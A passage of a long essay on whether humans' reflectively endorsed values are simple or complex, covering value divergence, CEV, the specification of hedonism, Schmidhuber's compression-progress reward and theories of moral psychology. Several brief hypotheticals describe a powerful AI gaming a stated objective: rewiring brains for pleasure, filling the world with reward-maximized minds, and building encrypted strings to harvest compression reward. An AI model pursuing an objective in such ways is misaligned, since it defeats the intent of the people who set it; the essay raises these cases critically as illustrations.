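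A monist might answer that there are facts about what each person would value after reflection, and that simplicity could be evidence about those facts. Such facts might even count as moral truths in Zhao's broad sense. But what a person would value depends partly on how much weight they give to simplicity while reflecting, so they would be treating simplicity as evidence about a result that their own preference for simplicity had helped produce.

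Zhao considers other reasons for wanting a simple theory and finds them weak. One is that a simple theory would be more convenient, but people make most everyday moral judgments quickly and without effort, while a utilitarian might have to work out the consequences of many possible acts. Another is that moral distinctions shouldn't be arbitrary. Shelly Kagan compares unexplained distinctions to a slaveholder's distinction between skin colors. Zhao replies that people reject that distinction on reflection but keep others that are just as unexplained, such as the one between drowning someone and letting them drown. Every theory must also end in at least one unexplained distinction, and Kagan's own theory ends in the distinction between producing the most good and producing less.

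Zhao concludes that if realism is false, moral theorizing should be mostly conservative. People would still repair inconsistencies that caused trouble and drop distinctions they couldn't endorse, but they would have no reason to abandon large parts of ordinary morality.

That leaves personal preference. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who did not believe in moral truths, wanted to be guided by general principles anyway, because he wished to be "whole and interconnected". Zhao objects that such a preference can't justify making demands on people who don't share it, for example by condemning them for refusing to kill one person to save five. But this is an objection to imposing a simple morality on others. Someone like Bennett could still end up with a short list of values, and someone without that wish could keep a long one.

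## The view that the result depends on who reflects and how

If someone like Bennett would end up with a short list of values and someone else with a long one, the question "Are reflective values complex?" has no single answer. One participant in the 2011 discussion reached this conclusion while arguing with Dai. The participant thought of reflective equilibrium as the point at which someone who could freely rewrite their own mind would stop making changes. They realized that they would begin by strengthening their safeguards against simplifying their values, while Dai would begin by weakening his, so the two could end up with very different values. The participant thought this made the idea almost useless for building AI, especially since a foolish person with the same freedom would reach a foolish result.

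Dai replied that people can diverge just by thinking, without rewriting their minds, if they start with different intuitions about how to resolve conflicts between their intuitions. He found this fairly obvious and was puzzled that Yudkowsky didn't acknowledge it when discussing CEV. Dai thought that Yudkowsky might be right about his own values staying complex but had no good reason to assume the same about everyone else's. A defender of complexity could still object to people who claimed to have simple values, but perhaps only on the grounds that their plans would be bad by the defender's values.

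### Which theory a person meets first

Dai also proposed a way that thinking could drive people apart. People's guesses about which of two shapes is bigger mostly fit the mathematical concept of area. Someone who notices this will treat the few guesses that don't fit as mistakes and correct them. Dai suggested that people do the same with moral intuitions. When most of their intuitions fit a principle, they assume the others are errors and replace them with what the principle implies.

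He thought this might explain why some people on LessWrong were utilitarians and others were egoists. They might have started with intuitions of different strengths, or they might have started with the same intuitions and learned about the two theories in a different order.

The order in which someone meets moral theories could affect which one he accepts. Suppose a man has ten moral judgments and accepts the first theory he meets that fits at least six of them. Utilitarianism fits judgments 1 to 7 and egoism fits judgments 4 to 10, so he could accept either. If he meets utilitarianism first, he changes judgments 8, 9 and 10 to agree with it. Egoism then fits only four of his judgments, and he rejects it. If he had met egoism first, he would have changed judgments 1, 2 and 3 and rejected utilitarianism for the same reason. His initial judgments matter too. If he had begun with the opposite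 views on judgments 9 and 10, egoism would have fit only five judgments, and he would have rejected it even if he had met it first.

In this example, he ends up with one short theory or another, so the order in which he reads determines what he values but hardly affects how long a description of his values is. Order could also affect the length. If he had read Ross first, he might have concluded that duties don't need a common explanation and stopped treating judgments that broke a pattern as errors.

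One commenter doubted that people sincerely adopt simple theories, because every simple theory recommends extreme behavior if followed to its conclusions. On this view, people keep their complicated motives and profess a theory because it helps them win arguments and allies. Dai thought adopting a theory does change what people consciously want, but that the conscious self controls only some of their behavior. For example, someone may sincerely want to eat less and still overeat. A pill that controlled appetite would let them act on that wish, and idealization might similarly give people's conscious aims much more power over their habits. If so, theories that have little effect on behavior today could have a large effect on reflective values.

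Another commenter said that if they found out they had accepted a theory only because they heard it first, they would want to discard it and return to their earlier views. If everyone felt this way, people's views would become more alike, but a convinced utilitarian might feel lucky to have heard the right theory first. Dai found it suspicious that the same habit of thought could lead to both utilitarianism and egoism, and he preferred not to make any irreversible change to his intuitions until he understood why.

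### Which ideal self counts

A good enough procedure might remove such accidents. Carlsmith has been drawn to the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of that person would value, but he sees three problems with it, which he calls indeterminacy, circularity and passivity.

They arise because a person has a tangle of desires, habits and beliefs rather than an explicitly stated goal. If a robot's program had a slot containing the words "maximize paperclips", engineers could make the robot far more intelligent and then check that the contents of the slot hadn't changed. Idealization is supposed to turn the human tangle into a definite set of values, so nobody can test a procedure by checking whether it preserved the values that were there before.

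*Indeterminacy* means that many procedures seem equally good and may give different results. Even giving people all the facts, which sounds neutral, doesn't settle how much honesty matters compared with kindness. The order in which people learn the facts may also matter, as it does in ordinary life. Someone whose new partner reads the Stoics and invests in cryptocurrency may soon be reading Seneca and spending time with libertarians.

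A person who knew everything would also be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Its ideal world is full of tiny mirrored machines that bounce light in intricate patterns. It tells him that this is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that he couldn't understand a fuller explanation. It adds that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether this being has discovered something precious or gone badly wrong, and he doubts that there is a fact of the matter.

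Choosing between procedures is circular if the right procedure is the one a person would choose after idealization, because they must first know which idealization to use. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting method to vote on it using the best method. A person's approval of a procedure after going through it isn't enough to justify it, because brainwashing could turn someone into a paperclip maximizer who was grateful for the change.

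Using the person's present views about how to reflect would avoid the circularity. But people are often torn about how to reflect too, and some might choose badly. Someone who hates doubt might choose a procedure that fixes their beliefs early, including the false ones.

*Passivity* is the problem of treating every choice as a guess about what an ideal self would choose. The ideal self would eventually face the same choice with no one left to consult, so someone has to decide without trying to match a standard. Carlsmith concludes that people partly create their values by choosing. When a friend was distressed that his ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that the friend could simply reject that self.

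If Carlsmith is right, there may be no fact yet about how long a description of someone's reflective values would be. One person might choose to live by a single principle, another might choose to keep every attachment they had, and neither would be making a mistake.

Indeterminacy has limits, though. Carlsmith thinks his many possible ideal selves would probably agree on a good deal. Hardly any of them would want to fill the universe with helium or spend their lives eating bricks, so doing either would be a mistake for him. Complexity could be another point of agreement. If every reasonable procedure gave a person a long list of values, their reflective values would be complex even if no two lists matched.

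Some people might trust idealization without knowing whether all procedures lead to the same values. They could reason that if the procedures do, they would lose by ignoring the result, and if not, they have nothing to lose because no result is better than another. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay answered that people with firm convictions do have something to lose. For example, the father who refused the pill would lose his special love for his daughter if he deferred to a procedure that happened to remove it.

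### Agreement that may not last

People who agree about many moral questions today might still disagree after reflection. Alexander (2018), in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, explains that agreement about ordinary cases can hide differences that appear only in extreme ones. People with strong arms usually have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arms rarely has the strongest grip. Similarly, the happiest countries differ depending on how researchers measure happiness. Scandinavian countries rank highest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they are asked about positive emotions, and African countries when they are asked how meaningful life is.

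A child learns the word "happy" from clear cases, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in constant pain. She can't tell from those cases which of the three measures the word refers to, because the millionaire is happier by all three. Two people might agree on 99.9% of questions about who is happier and never realize that they had learned slightly different concepts.

Alexander thinks people learn moral concepts in much the same way, which is why his train lines run together through the city and separate later. The lines can also separate within one person. He describes his own morality as an attempt to follow all of them at once, and when they separate, every direction seems repugnant to him because each abandons something he cares about. Even a complete record of his judgments about ordinary life wouldn't determine which line he would take after more reflection, or whether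 he would keep trying to combine them.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar argument about humanity as a whole. Much of today's agreement is about things that are useful for almost any purpose. Hedonists want people to be healthy, and so do those who think a good life means getting what you want. But as technology improves, hedonists might aim for an undifferentiated bliss in which people hardly have preferences at all, and the other group might regard that as a loss.

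People also have practical reasons to conform. Under pressure from the US government, the Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 after its president announced a revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Agreement reached this way may not last once the pressure ends.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that people have done very little moral reflection so far, so their values could move much further apart as they reflect more. Similarly, two walkers who leave the same spot will be close together after 10 metres whatever directions they take, but after 100 miles even a slight difference in direction will have taken them far apart. Future technology could increase the differences between people, because some might stay biologically human while others upload their minds to computers and redesign themselves.

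They picture reflection as at least partly a random walk through a space of possible views. In a simple version of this model, two people start with the same views and each takes *n* steps of equal length in random directions. The typical distance between them (the root mean square) is then √(2*n*) steps, or about 1,400 steps after a million. If both also move 1% of the way toward the same fixed point before each random step, the typical distance levels off at about 10 steps. A weak common influence could therefore keep people fairly close together, as long as it never stopped.

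### Choices that nothing settles

MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly argue that no such influence would be strong enough to make people converge if there are no moral truths independent of people's minds. Like Carlsmith, they focus on the view that ties value to each person's idealized self. An objectively correct way to idealize people might make them converge, but someone who doubts objective moral truths has little reason to believe such a way exists, or to follow it instead of the way they prefer.

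If people reflect in their own preferred ways, the procedure has what MacAskill and Moorhouse call "free parameters", settings that people could choose differently without making a mistake. People have to decide how much consistency matters, which arguments should persuade them, and how far they are willing to move from their present values. They also have to decide how much weight to give simplicity compared with their original intuitions, the choice that separated the woman's three sets of principles.

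Moral theories also leave details open, so two people who accept the same theory could still value different things. Two classical utilitarians would have to agree on what pleasure is, which kinds of brain or machine produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including ones nobody has had yet. MacAskill and Moorhouse think shared human preferences are much too weak to settle all this, and they compare reaching agreement to two people picking the same needle out of "an astronomical haystack". People who value several things would have even more to settle, such as how to trade them off against each other and how quickly each loses value as there is more of it.

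This is strong evidence against *exact* agreement, which MacAskill and Moorhouse need because they think most plausible views are fussy, so that a near miss would lose most of the value. It is weaker evidence about complexity. The two utilitarians might never agree on the best experience, yet their values could take about equally long to describe. The procedure's free parameters matter more for complexity, because the weight a person gives simplicity could directly affect how many values they keep.

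### What might bring people together

Human values might converge under ideal reflection because humans have similar bodies, genes and brains, and learn from their cultures in similar ways. In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith argues that nobody has shown these similarities to be enough, and he calls convergence a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

Carlsmith bases his doubt on an argument that Soares and Yudkowsky make about AI. Soares expects the first artificial minds to be a mess of interconnected parts with no clearly separate goal. Their eventual goals would depend on the details of how they resolved their internal conflicts. Yudkowsky adds that failed predictions prompt a mind to correct its false beliefs, but goals aren't corrected in the same way. A mind that reflects on its goals could therefore settle on any of many consistent sets. Carlsmith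 asks which part of this argument doesn't apply to humans, whose minds are also messy and who also have to resolve internal conflicts.

Carlsmith acknowledges that humans start much closer to each other than to an AI, but it is unclear how close they must start to reach the same values. In a later essay, he guessed that slightly different versions of the same person would often do so. That would make dependence on small accidents, such as which book someone read first, less worrying, but it is less relevant to people who start with quite different values. Many human values are also partial, so people with the same psychology can want incompatible things. In Carlsmith's example, two egoists, Bob and Sally, each want good things for themselves.

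A better-supported reason for optimism is that many moral disagreements depend on mistakes. Two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different effects on society. Others may share a principle but misapply it, and would see the error once someone explained it. Idealization should remove both kinds of mistake. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this would bring people closer and expect advanced AI to help, but they think people could still diverge without any factual or logical mistake. Removing mistakes could also reveal disagreements. Two people who oppose euthanasia because they expect abuses might learn that a certain law would prevent those abuses. One might then support the law, while the other realized that they object to killing in any circumstances.

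Moral truths would be a stronger common influence, if they exist and reflection reliably finds them. People should then come to hold the same moral beliefs, and perhaps aliens and AIs should too. Alexander compares moral systems that diverge in extreme cases to train lines that separate. He says this divergence troubles only people like him, who think morality depends on their own conception of it, and that others can just do whatever is actually right.

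MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that realism makes convergence more likely, but expect the correct view to seem weird or even alien to most people. Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs motivate people automatically. If these beliefs do motivate people automatically, people might avoid learning truths that would make them act against their own interests; otherwise, they might learn the truth and not care.

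Avoiding the truth is less of a problem for reflective values than for real societies, because idealization gives people the relevant information whether or not they would have looked for it. Not caring about morality is a problem for both, since even a fully informed person might know which outcome was morally best and still want a different one. So if moral realism is true, people could come to share the same moral beliefs and still have different values.

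### A group that disagrees

Dai considered divergence bad news for CEV, which acts on wishes that people's extrapolated selves share. But a group can disagree a great deal and still have a short collective description, so divergence doesn't imply that humanity's reflective values, taken together, would be extremely complex.

Suppose that 8 billion people reflected and ended up with 32 different moral theories, each 1,000 bits long. Together, the theories would take 32,000 bits. An AI that weighed them by their support would also need the number of people who held each one. Any number up to 8 billion fits into 33 bits, so the 32 numbers would take 1,056 bits. The total is about 33,000 bits, or 4 kilobytes, which is less than two pages of code. The AI would also need a single rule for combining the theories, which would add to this total.

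The description would be much longer if it had to record who held which theory, perhaps so that everyone could live by their own. Identifying one theory out of 32 takes 5 bits, so a record for 8 billion people would take up to 40 billion bits, or 5 gigabytes.

The amount of conflict between people's values is a poor guide to how long a description of those values must be. Eight billion egoists would have eight billion competing aims, but the single rule that each person wants their own happiness would cover them all. Given a description of the people, this rule adds almost no length. A rule that parents put their own children first would be nearly as short, because anyone could find out who a child's parents are without studying anyone's values.

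Attachments that no general rule predicts are different. Suppose each person loved five particular friends and would still love them after reflection. Picking out one person from 8 billion takes 33 bits, so the list of friends would take

8,000,000,000 × 5 × 33 ≈ 1.3 trillion bits,

or about 165 gigabytes. If every friendship were mutual, listing each one once would roughly halve this. A fuller account of why people loved their friends would be longer still. Yet each person's list would add only 165 bits to their own values, so everyone's reflective values could fit on a page while humanity's filled a large disk.

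## How much information a simple value contains

The 1,000 bits allowed for each moral theory in that calculation were a guess, because nobody has written a moral theory as a program. Hedonistic utilitarianism is the obvious one to try writing this way. A participant in the 2011 discussion argued that even theories like this have many independent dimensions, and that changing one leads to dramatically different preferences.

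The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* breaks the classic form of utilitarianism into eleven claims. These include the claims that only consequences make acts right or wrong, that actual rather than foreseeable consequences matter, that only pleasure and pain make consequences good or bad, and that the total matters rather than the average. Most pairs of these claims are logically independent, so a person can accept some and reject others. A program would have to settle all of them, along with several questions that aren't apparent from the English wording.

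### What the program has to specify

Maximizing pleasure first requires a definition of pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm consider two and ask what a very powerful AI might do with each. The first comes from neuroscience, where many researchers think pleasure is a "pleasure gloss" rather than a sensation. In their view, small regions of the brain called hedonic hotspots add this gloss to sensations that aren't pleasant in themselves. An AI that maximized the gloss in humans might apply it to everything people feel, or it might rebuild their brains to get as much gloss as possible from lying motionless on the ground.

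The other definition counts any reward signal, in a brain or a computer, as pleasure. An AI using this definition might fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each with its reward signal set as high as possible. This future might contain no humans. If a bare reward signal doesn't feel like anything, the future might also contain no pleasure in the sense hedonists care about.

Muehlhauser and Helm take people's present dislike of such futures as a sign that people value more than pleasure. But even someone whose reflective values were purely hedonistic would care about the difference between the two futures, since they might think one was very good and the other worthless.

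MacAskill and Moorhouse argued that even hedonists who agreed on a definition might never agree on the best experience. Carlsmith asks what would stop them from splitting into groups, one wanting to fill the universe with "hedonium-1", another with "hedonium-2", and so on. Each group might regard the others as little better than paperclip maximizers. The stakes would depend on what they disagreed about. If the hedonium-1 group thought hedonium-2 was 98% as pleasant, it would lose little by getting a universe of hedonium-2, but it would lose everything if it thought hedonium-2 wasn't conscious.

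The program also has to measure how intense a pleasure is. The participant in the 2011 discussion asked whether storing a bigger number in a register could make a being ten times more valuable. Intensity is hard to measure even in humans. A person's choices show which of two things they prefer, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they can't show whether one person's preference or pleasure is stronger than another's.

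The program also needs an exchange rate between pleasure and pain, because people sometimes feel both at once and sometimes feel neither. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pleasure*, psychologists allow that positive and negative feelings may not be opposite directions on a single scale. If they aren't, a brain scan could not supply the exchange rate, and the programmers would have to choose one.

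Another question is whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences or one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that there are two, because otherwise torturing someone would be less bad, or not bad at all, if an exact copy of the resulting brain state existed elsewhere. He adds that some computers, such as ones with unreliable parts, could produce a fractional number of identical experiences. Dai had a different intuition, suggesting in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* that extra identical copies of a person add little value. This would explain why people see so little value in a universe full of copies of one blissful mind.

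Whether identical experiences count separately could change what a hedonist would want. Suppose an AI can run a trillion blissful minds. If copies count separately, it should find the most pleasant experience and run it a trillion times, but if identical experiences count only once, it should give each mind a different one. A hedonist who held the second view would therefore want a varied future without valuing variety for its own sake.

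Whether to maximize total or average pleasure matters just as much. Suppose one future contains a single mind with a pleasure level of 100, and another contains a trillion minds at level 99. The second has almost a trillion times the total pleasure of the first, but a slightly lower average.

Totals and averages are both problematic if the universe is infinite. Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, notes that the world might well contain infinitely many happy people and infinitely many sad ones. The amounts of happiness and suffering would then both be infinite, and people could change either only by a finite amount. Theories that add up value therefore seem to imply that it never matters what anyone does.

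A program might avoid this by starting at some point, counting outward and taking the average, but the result would depend on where people were standing. Suppose each happy person counts as +1 and each sad person as −1. If they stand in a line that repeats happy, happy, sad forever, the average approaches (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or 1/3. Because there are infinitely many of each, the same people could rearrange themselves to repeat happy, sad, sad. The average would then approach −1/3, although nobody had become less happy.

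### Short to state but hard to guess

Suppose, to put invented numbers on this, that a hedonist's program has to settle twelve independent questions and that each has three possible answers. That makes

3¹² = 531,441

different theories. Picking out one of them takes log₂ 531,441, or about 19 bits, which is less than three characters of ordinary text. Yet someone who picked at random would have only a 1 in 531,441 chance of choosing the theory they would accept after reflection. Even someone with a 90% chance of being right about each question would get all twelve right only about 28% of the time. A value can therefore be very short to state and still be very unlikely to be guessed.

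People have no intuitions about some of these questions. Dai asked whether they could reasonably treat this as indifference instead of uncertainty, which would improve the odds. If a hedonist didn't care how four of the twelve questions were answered, 81 of the theories would suit them equally well, and a random guess would succeed 1 time in 6,561. Indifference seems reasonable for fine details but not for the largest questions. A hedonist can hardly be indifferent about whether bare reward signals count as pleasure, because the answer could decide whether a future contains anything good.

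The 19 bits also only identify which options were chosen from a list. The program must contain a full definition of each one. Choosing "gloss from hedonic hotspots" from three options takes 1.6 bits, but a program that had to find hotspots in an arbitrary arrangement of atoms would need a description of what they are. Rules for totals, averages and copies are probably short by comparison, so the definition of pleasure would probably make up most of the program's length.

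### Whether science could define pleasure briefly

That definition might be short if pleasure is a *natural kind*, a category that exists in nature whether or not people have a word for it. People once recognized gold by its color, weight and softness, and had trouble telling it from similar metals. Chemists can now define it as the element whose atoms have 79 protons. With a finished science of consciousness, people might be able to define pleasure just as briefly.

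Philosophers haven't found such a definition by examining their own experiences. The pleasure of a massage doesn't seem to have much in common with the pleasure of a good book, a difficulty they call the heterogeneity problem. Some conclude that experiences count as pleasures because of the person's attitude to them, such as wanting or liking them. Others think that all pleasures share a felt quality, which might be a separate feeling or a dimension of experience, as loudness is a dimension of sound.

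Broi (2022), in *From the Heterogeneity Problem to a Natural-Kind Approach to Pleasure*, argues that introspection can't settle whether all pleasures have something in common. Philosophers disagree about whether their own pleasures do, and people are poor at separating the parts of an experience. For example, the flavor of a strawberry combines taste and smell, but nobody can pick out the two by attending to the flavor. Broi proposes asking instead whether pleasure is a natural kind and, if so, what it consists of, which would let philosophers use evidence from neuroscience.

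The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) says that new science could show that pleasure is not a single kind of thing. It also describes how Sidgwick, who couldn't find any feeling common to all his pleasures, defined pleasure as experience that is desirable for how it feels. If that is the best available definition, a program that specifies hedonism would need an account of which feelings are desirable. That account could be a long list, which would make hedonism much longer to specify than it looks.

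Even a successful science might not give a short definition. The kind might turn out to be a mechanism in mammalian brains, and its description could take many pages and not apply to digital minds. A more abstract definition, perhaps in terms of how a system processes information, could be shorter and apply more widely. Neither definition would settle every question on the list. Someone could know every physical fact about Bostrom's two brains and still wonder whether to count one experience or two, and no experiment could show whether totals matter more than averages.

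The participant who raised the objection in 2011 found the record discouraging because, in sixty years, utilitarians had not produced a theory precise enough to apply without relying on intuition in particular cases. Dai replied that utilitarians had had little reason to try until recently, that some of the problems were new, and that science could help with others, such as identifying pleasure and pain.

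Dai also replied that the objection seemed to be that human values are complex because *all* values are, which doesn't show that human values are much more complex than a pleasure maximizer's. The participant agreed that this was the point, and was more confident of it than of the evolutionary argument for many separate drives.

Dai's reply is strong because pluralists face the same questions. Pleasure is on Frankena's list, so defining it lengthens a pluralist's program as much as a hedonist's. The pluralist's program must also define friendship, beauty, freedom and the other goods on the list, and specify how to weigh them all against each other. If pleasure took fifty pages of code to define, hedonism would fail Yudkowsky's informal one-page test, but it would still be far simpler than a patchwork of human drives. The open questions therefore make it less likely that anyone will write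 down the right simple theory, but they hardly narrow the gap in complexity between simple theories and complex ones.

### Preferences and compression

Other candidates for a single value raise similar questions. One is giving people whatever they want, which might avoid the need to define pleasure. But Muehlhauser and Helm point out that people's preferences are inconsistent and often conflict with other people's. An AI might also satisfy more desires by rewiring everyone to want only to lie quietly on the ground than by building a utopia that suited their current desires.

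To prevent this, the program would have to specify which preferences count, and whether those include preferences the AI has created. It would also have to handle preferences based on mistakes, such as wanting to drink a glass of acid because you think it is beer. One remedy is to count only informed desires that would survive therapy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it is doubtful that such limits can solve every problem without assuming which preferences are for good things. A program that contained those assumptions would partly be a list of goods.

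Schmidhuber's proposal looks more promising as a short program because it is already mathematical. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007), Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, described how intelligent agents "function or should function". They store everything they observe and keep looking for shorter ways to encode it. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, rewards an agent whenever it finds one. If *h* is everything the agent has observed and C(p, h) is the cost of encoding it with compressor p, the reward is

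C(old compressor, h) − C(new compressor, h),

or the number of bits saved. The law of gravity earns a large reward because it greatly shortens the record of falling apples and other objects. An agent in a dark room soon earns nothing because it has nothing left to compress, and an agent watching static on a screen earns nothing because static can't be compressed. Schmidhuber uses the same principle to explain curiosity, beauty, music and jokes, and in a 2009 talk he proposed it as the best and most moral goal for an AI.

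The formula is short but leaves several choices open. Someone has to choose the compressor, which could be anything from a simple linear predictor to a large neural network. They also have to decide whether to count running time as well as length, and how to combine this reward with others that Schmidhuber treats separately, such as the comfort of a hot bath on a cold day. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, which is about self-improving AI rather than ethics, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) argue that an agent should look for data that it *expects* to compress further. What it expects depends on its initial assumptions about which data are likely, so those have to be chosen too. Two standard sets of assumptions lead to very different forecasts from the same record of past progress.

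A thought experiment by Steve Rayhawk shows how much one of these choices can matter. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) describes an agent that observes the output of a random number generator. Suppose the generator turns a 40-bit starting number, or seed, into a sequence of 2⁴⁰ bits, about 1.1 trillion. The sequence looks random, so an agent without enough computing power to try every seed has to store the whole thing. If it then looks up the seed, it can replace the sequence with those 40 bits and the generator's short code. It earns a reward of about 1.1 trillion bits for reading one number, which most people would find very uninteresting. Yudkowsky raised a similar objection at the 2009 talk, suggesting that the AI would build devices to encrypt long, regular strings and then reveal the keys.

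The size of the reward depends on how the agent scores programs. If it counts only their length and can use programs of any speed, a short program that tries every seed will already have compressed the sequence, and looking up the seed saves nothing. If it also counts the logarithm of the running time, looking up the seed saves only around 5 bits. But Schmidhuber intended the principle for agents with limited computing power, which can't run such slow programs, and for them the reward is still enormous.

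Looks suggests weighting the data by importance, so that an agent earns nothing for compressing Rayhawk's sequence but something for compressing pictures of faces or the knowledge in books. This would deal with the example, but the program would then have to include the weights, and a full set of them might be about as long as the list of human interests the formula was supposed to replace.

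## Whether moral judgment has one psychological source or several

Bentham and Schmidhuber each started with a principle and tried to show that it covered everything people value. A short description of human values might also come from studying the mental processes behind moral judgment. People condemn murder, jumping a queue, burning a flag and sleeping with a sibling, and a complete list of what they condemn would be very long. But all these judgments might come from one *value generator*, a psychological mechanism that produces many particular moral judgments from a few inputs.

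If moral judgments all come from one mechanism, people who reflected on their morality might decide that this mechanism was what they had cared about all along. They could then keep it and drop the list of particular values it produces, much as someone who has learned to multiply no longer needs a table of products. If moral judgments come from several unrelated mechanisms, reflection has no such obvious endpoint. This dispute is about how minds work, while the separate dispute between philosophical monists and pluralists is about what has value.

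### Several foundations, or seven kinds of cooperation

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed moral foundations theory, the best-known account on which moral judgment has several sources. According to UK Values' *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, the theory holds that people are born with a "first draft" of a moral mind, which their culture then edits. Human ancestors faced many different problems in living together, so the draft contains several kinds of moral intuition. The original five were care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Each has its own triggers. Seeing someone in distress triggers care, for example, while incest or a taboo food triggers purity.

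Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires. Researchers ask people about many moral concerns and check which answers rise and fall together. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* reports the results for 30 societies. The answers fitted at least five groups, although the link between a question and its group was stronger in some cultures than in others. Mohammad Atari and colleagues then revised the questionnaire in *Morality beyond the WEIRD* (2023), using data from 25 populations. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) They found that fairness was two separate foundations, equality and proportionality, which brought the total to six. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* mentions liberty, honor and ownership as possible further foundations.

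These studies show that some moral attitudes go together, but they don't show that each group has its own mechanism. People's opinions about jazz, opera and folk music would also form groups, though listeners presumably use the same sense of hearing for all three. Some of the foundations may not be moral at all. *Values in Context* (2024) found that a person's foundations may predict which side they take on an issue better than whether they see it as a moral issue, and it suggests that respect for authority might be closer to a convention.

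The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues divide morality differently. In their theory, called "morality as cooperation," moral rules solve recurring problems of cooperation, and each kind of problem has its own kind of morality. They list seven kinds of good behavior: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favors, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting what others already possess.

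To test this, they searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral judgments about the seven cooperative behaviors. They found 962, and in 961 of them people regarded the behavior as good. In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the search to 256 societies, using a computer to look for relevant words, and again found most of the seven in most societies and in every region.

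That is impressive evidence that people everywhere approve of cooperation. It is weaker evidence about how many mechanisms they have, because a single mechanism for approving of anything cooperative would produce the same record. The theory could count as having seven sources or one, depending on whether we count the kinds of cooperation or the function they share. The search also covered only behavior already on the theory's list, so it could not show how much of morality lies outside that list.

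Researchers have compared the two theories by giving people both questionnaires. The one based on cooperation better predicted how generously and cooperatively people behaved. The foundations questionnaire better described what people say about morality, and the researchers thought its structure was, for now, a usable description of the moral domain. Neither result shows which mechanisms produce moral judgments.

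Other psychologists think morality consists of a very large number of overlapping rules that vary with period, culture, context and social role and have no features in common. Of all the psychological theories, this one would best fit the strong thesis.

### One template of harm

In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray (2018) propose a rival to moral foundations theory. They introduce it with the sentence "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried." Readers don't know what "gished" means, but they at once take the man to be doing something wrong. Schein and Gray think this is because the sentence describes an intentional agent damaging a vulnerable victim, which is what they mean by harm. "Dyadic" refers to these two parties. On their theory, the more closely an act fits this template, the more people condemn it, provided that the act also breaks a norm and arouses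 some negative feeling.

In Schein and Gray's account, moral judgment depends on the harm people perceive. They describe two turkey farmers, one who keeps his birds in tiny cages and sees only economics, and another who sees a rich mental life in his birds and hates the idea of hurting them. They also discuss the Brahman belief that it is gravely wrong for an eldest son to eat chicken after his father's funeral. Brahmans believe that the son's vegetarian diet cleanses his father's soul, and that by eating chicken he condemns it to endless suffering. Anyone who shared this belief would understand the judgment, though to an outsider it looks like a rule about purity.

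Schein and Gray therefore accept that people have many moral values but deny that each value has its own mechanism. They compare morality to origami, in which endless shapes come from one kind of paper. Gray and Pratt (2024), in *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics*, similarly say that perceived harm depends on culture, which allows "many values to arise from a common moral mind".

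In *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues (2026) apply the dyadic theory to politics. They measured how vulnerable to harm people thought various targets were, and found four clusters of targets: the environment, outsider groups, the powerful and the divine. These assumptions about vulnerability predicted people's moral judgments and charitable behavior, and usually explained the link between political ideology and moral judgment better than the moral foundations did. Changing the assumptions experimentally also affected people's moral evaluations. This is some of the best recent evidence for the dyadic theory because it shows that beliefs about victims influence moral judgment, though it doesn't rule out other influences.

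### One imagined agreement

Contractualist theories propose a different single source. They hold that people judge an act by whether everyone affected could agree to it. Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber argue that this tendency evolved because human ancestors could choose whom to work with, and anyone who took more than a fair share lost partners to those who didn't. This gave people a sense of fairness that leads them to judge each other as if they had all signed a contract.

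*Resource-rational contractualism*, by Levine, Chater, Tenenbaum and Cushman, turns the idea into a theory of how people think. According to the theory, as described in *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment* (Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the best way to make a decision that affects others would be to bring everyone together to negotiate under ideal conditions. That is almost never practical, so people approximate the result with methods that take less time and effort.

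Suppose a traveler whose flight is about to leave asks to go to the front of an airport queue. The rule "wait your turn" is quick to apply and usually gives the answer that everyone in the queue would have agreed to, but here it may not. Someone who thinks harder can imagine the queue negotiating, and may conclude that the others would let the traveler through because each of them would want the same in an emergency. According to the theory, people make this extra effort when more is at stake, and researchers who varied the stakes in two moral dilemmas found that they did.

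Critics question how much the theory covers. *Resource-rational contractualism* appeared with 27 commentaries, published in June 2026. In *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, Lloyd argues that the theory has trouble explaining ordinary judgments about animals and people not yet born. A pig can't negotiate, but most people think it is wrong to torture one. Lloyd also thinks Levine and colleagues underestimate how many judgments rival theories can explain, such as those based on consequences or duties. If several single-source theories can each explain most moral judgments, their success isn't much evidence that any of them describes the mechanism people use.

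### Wrongs without victims

The dispute between the foundations theory and the dyadic theory has centered on acts that seem wrong but harm nobody. If people condemn such acts without perceiving any harm, harm isn't the only source of moral judgment.

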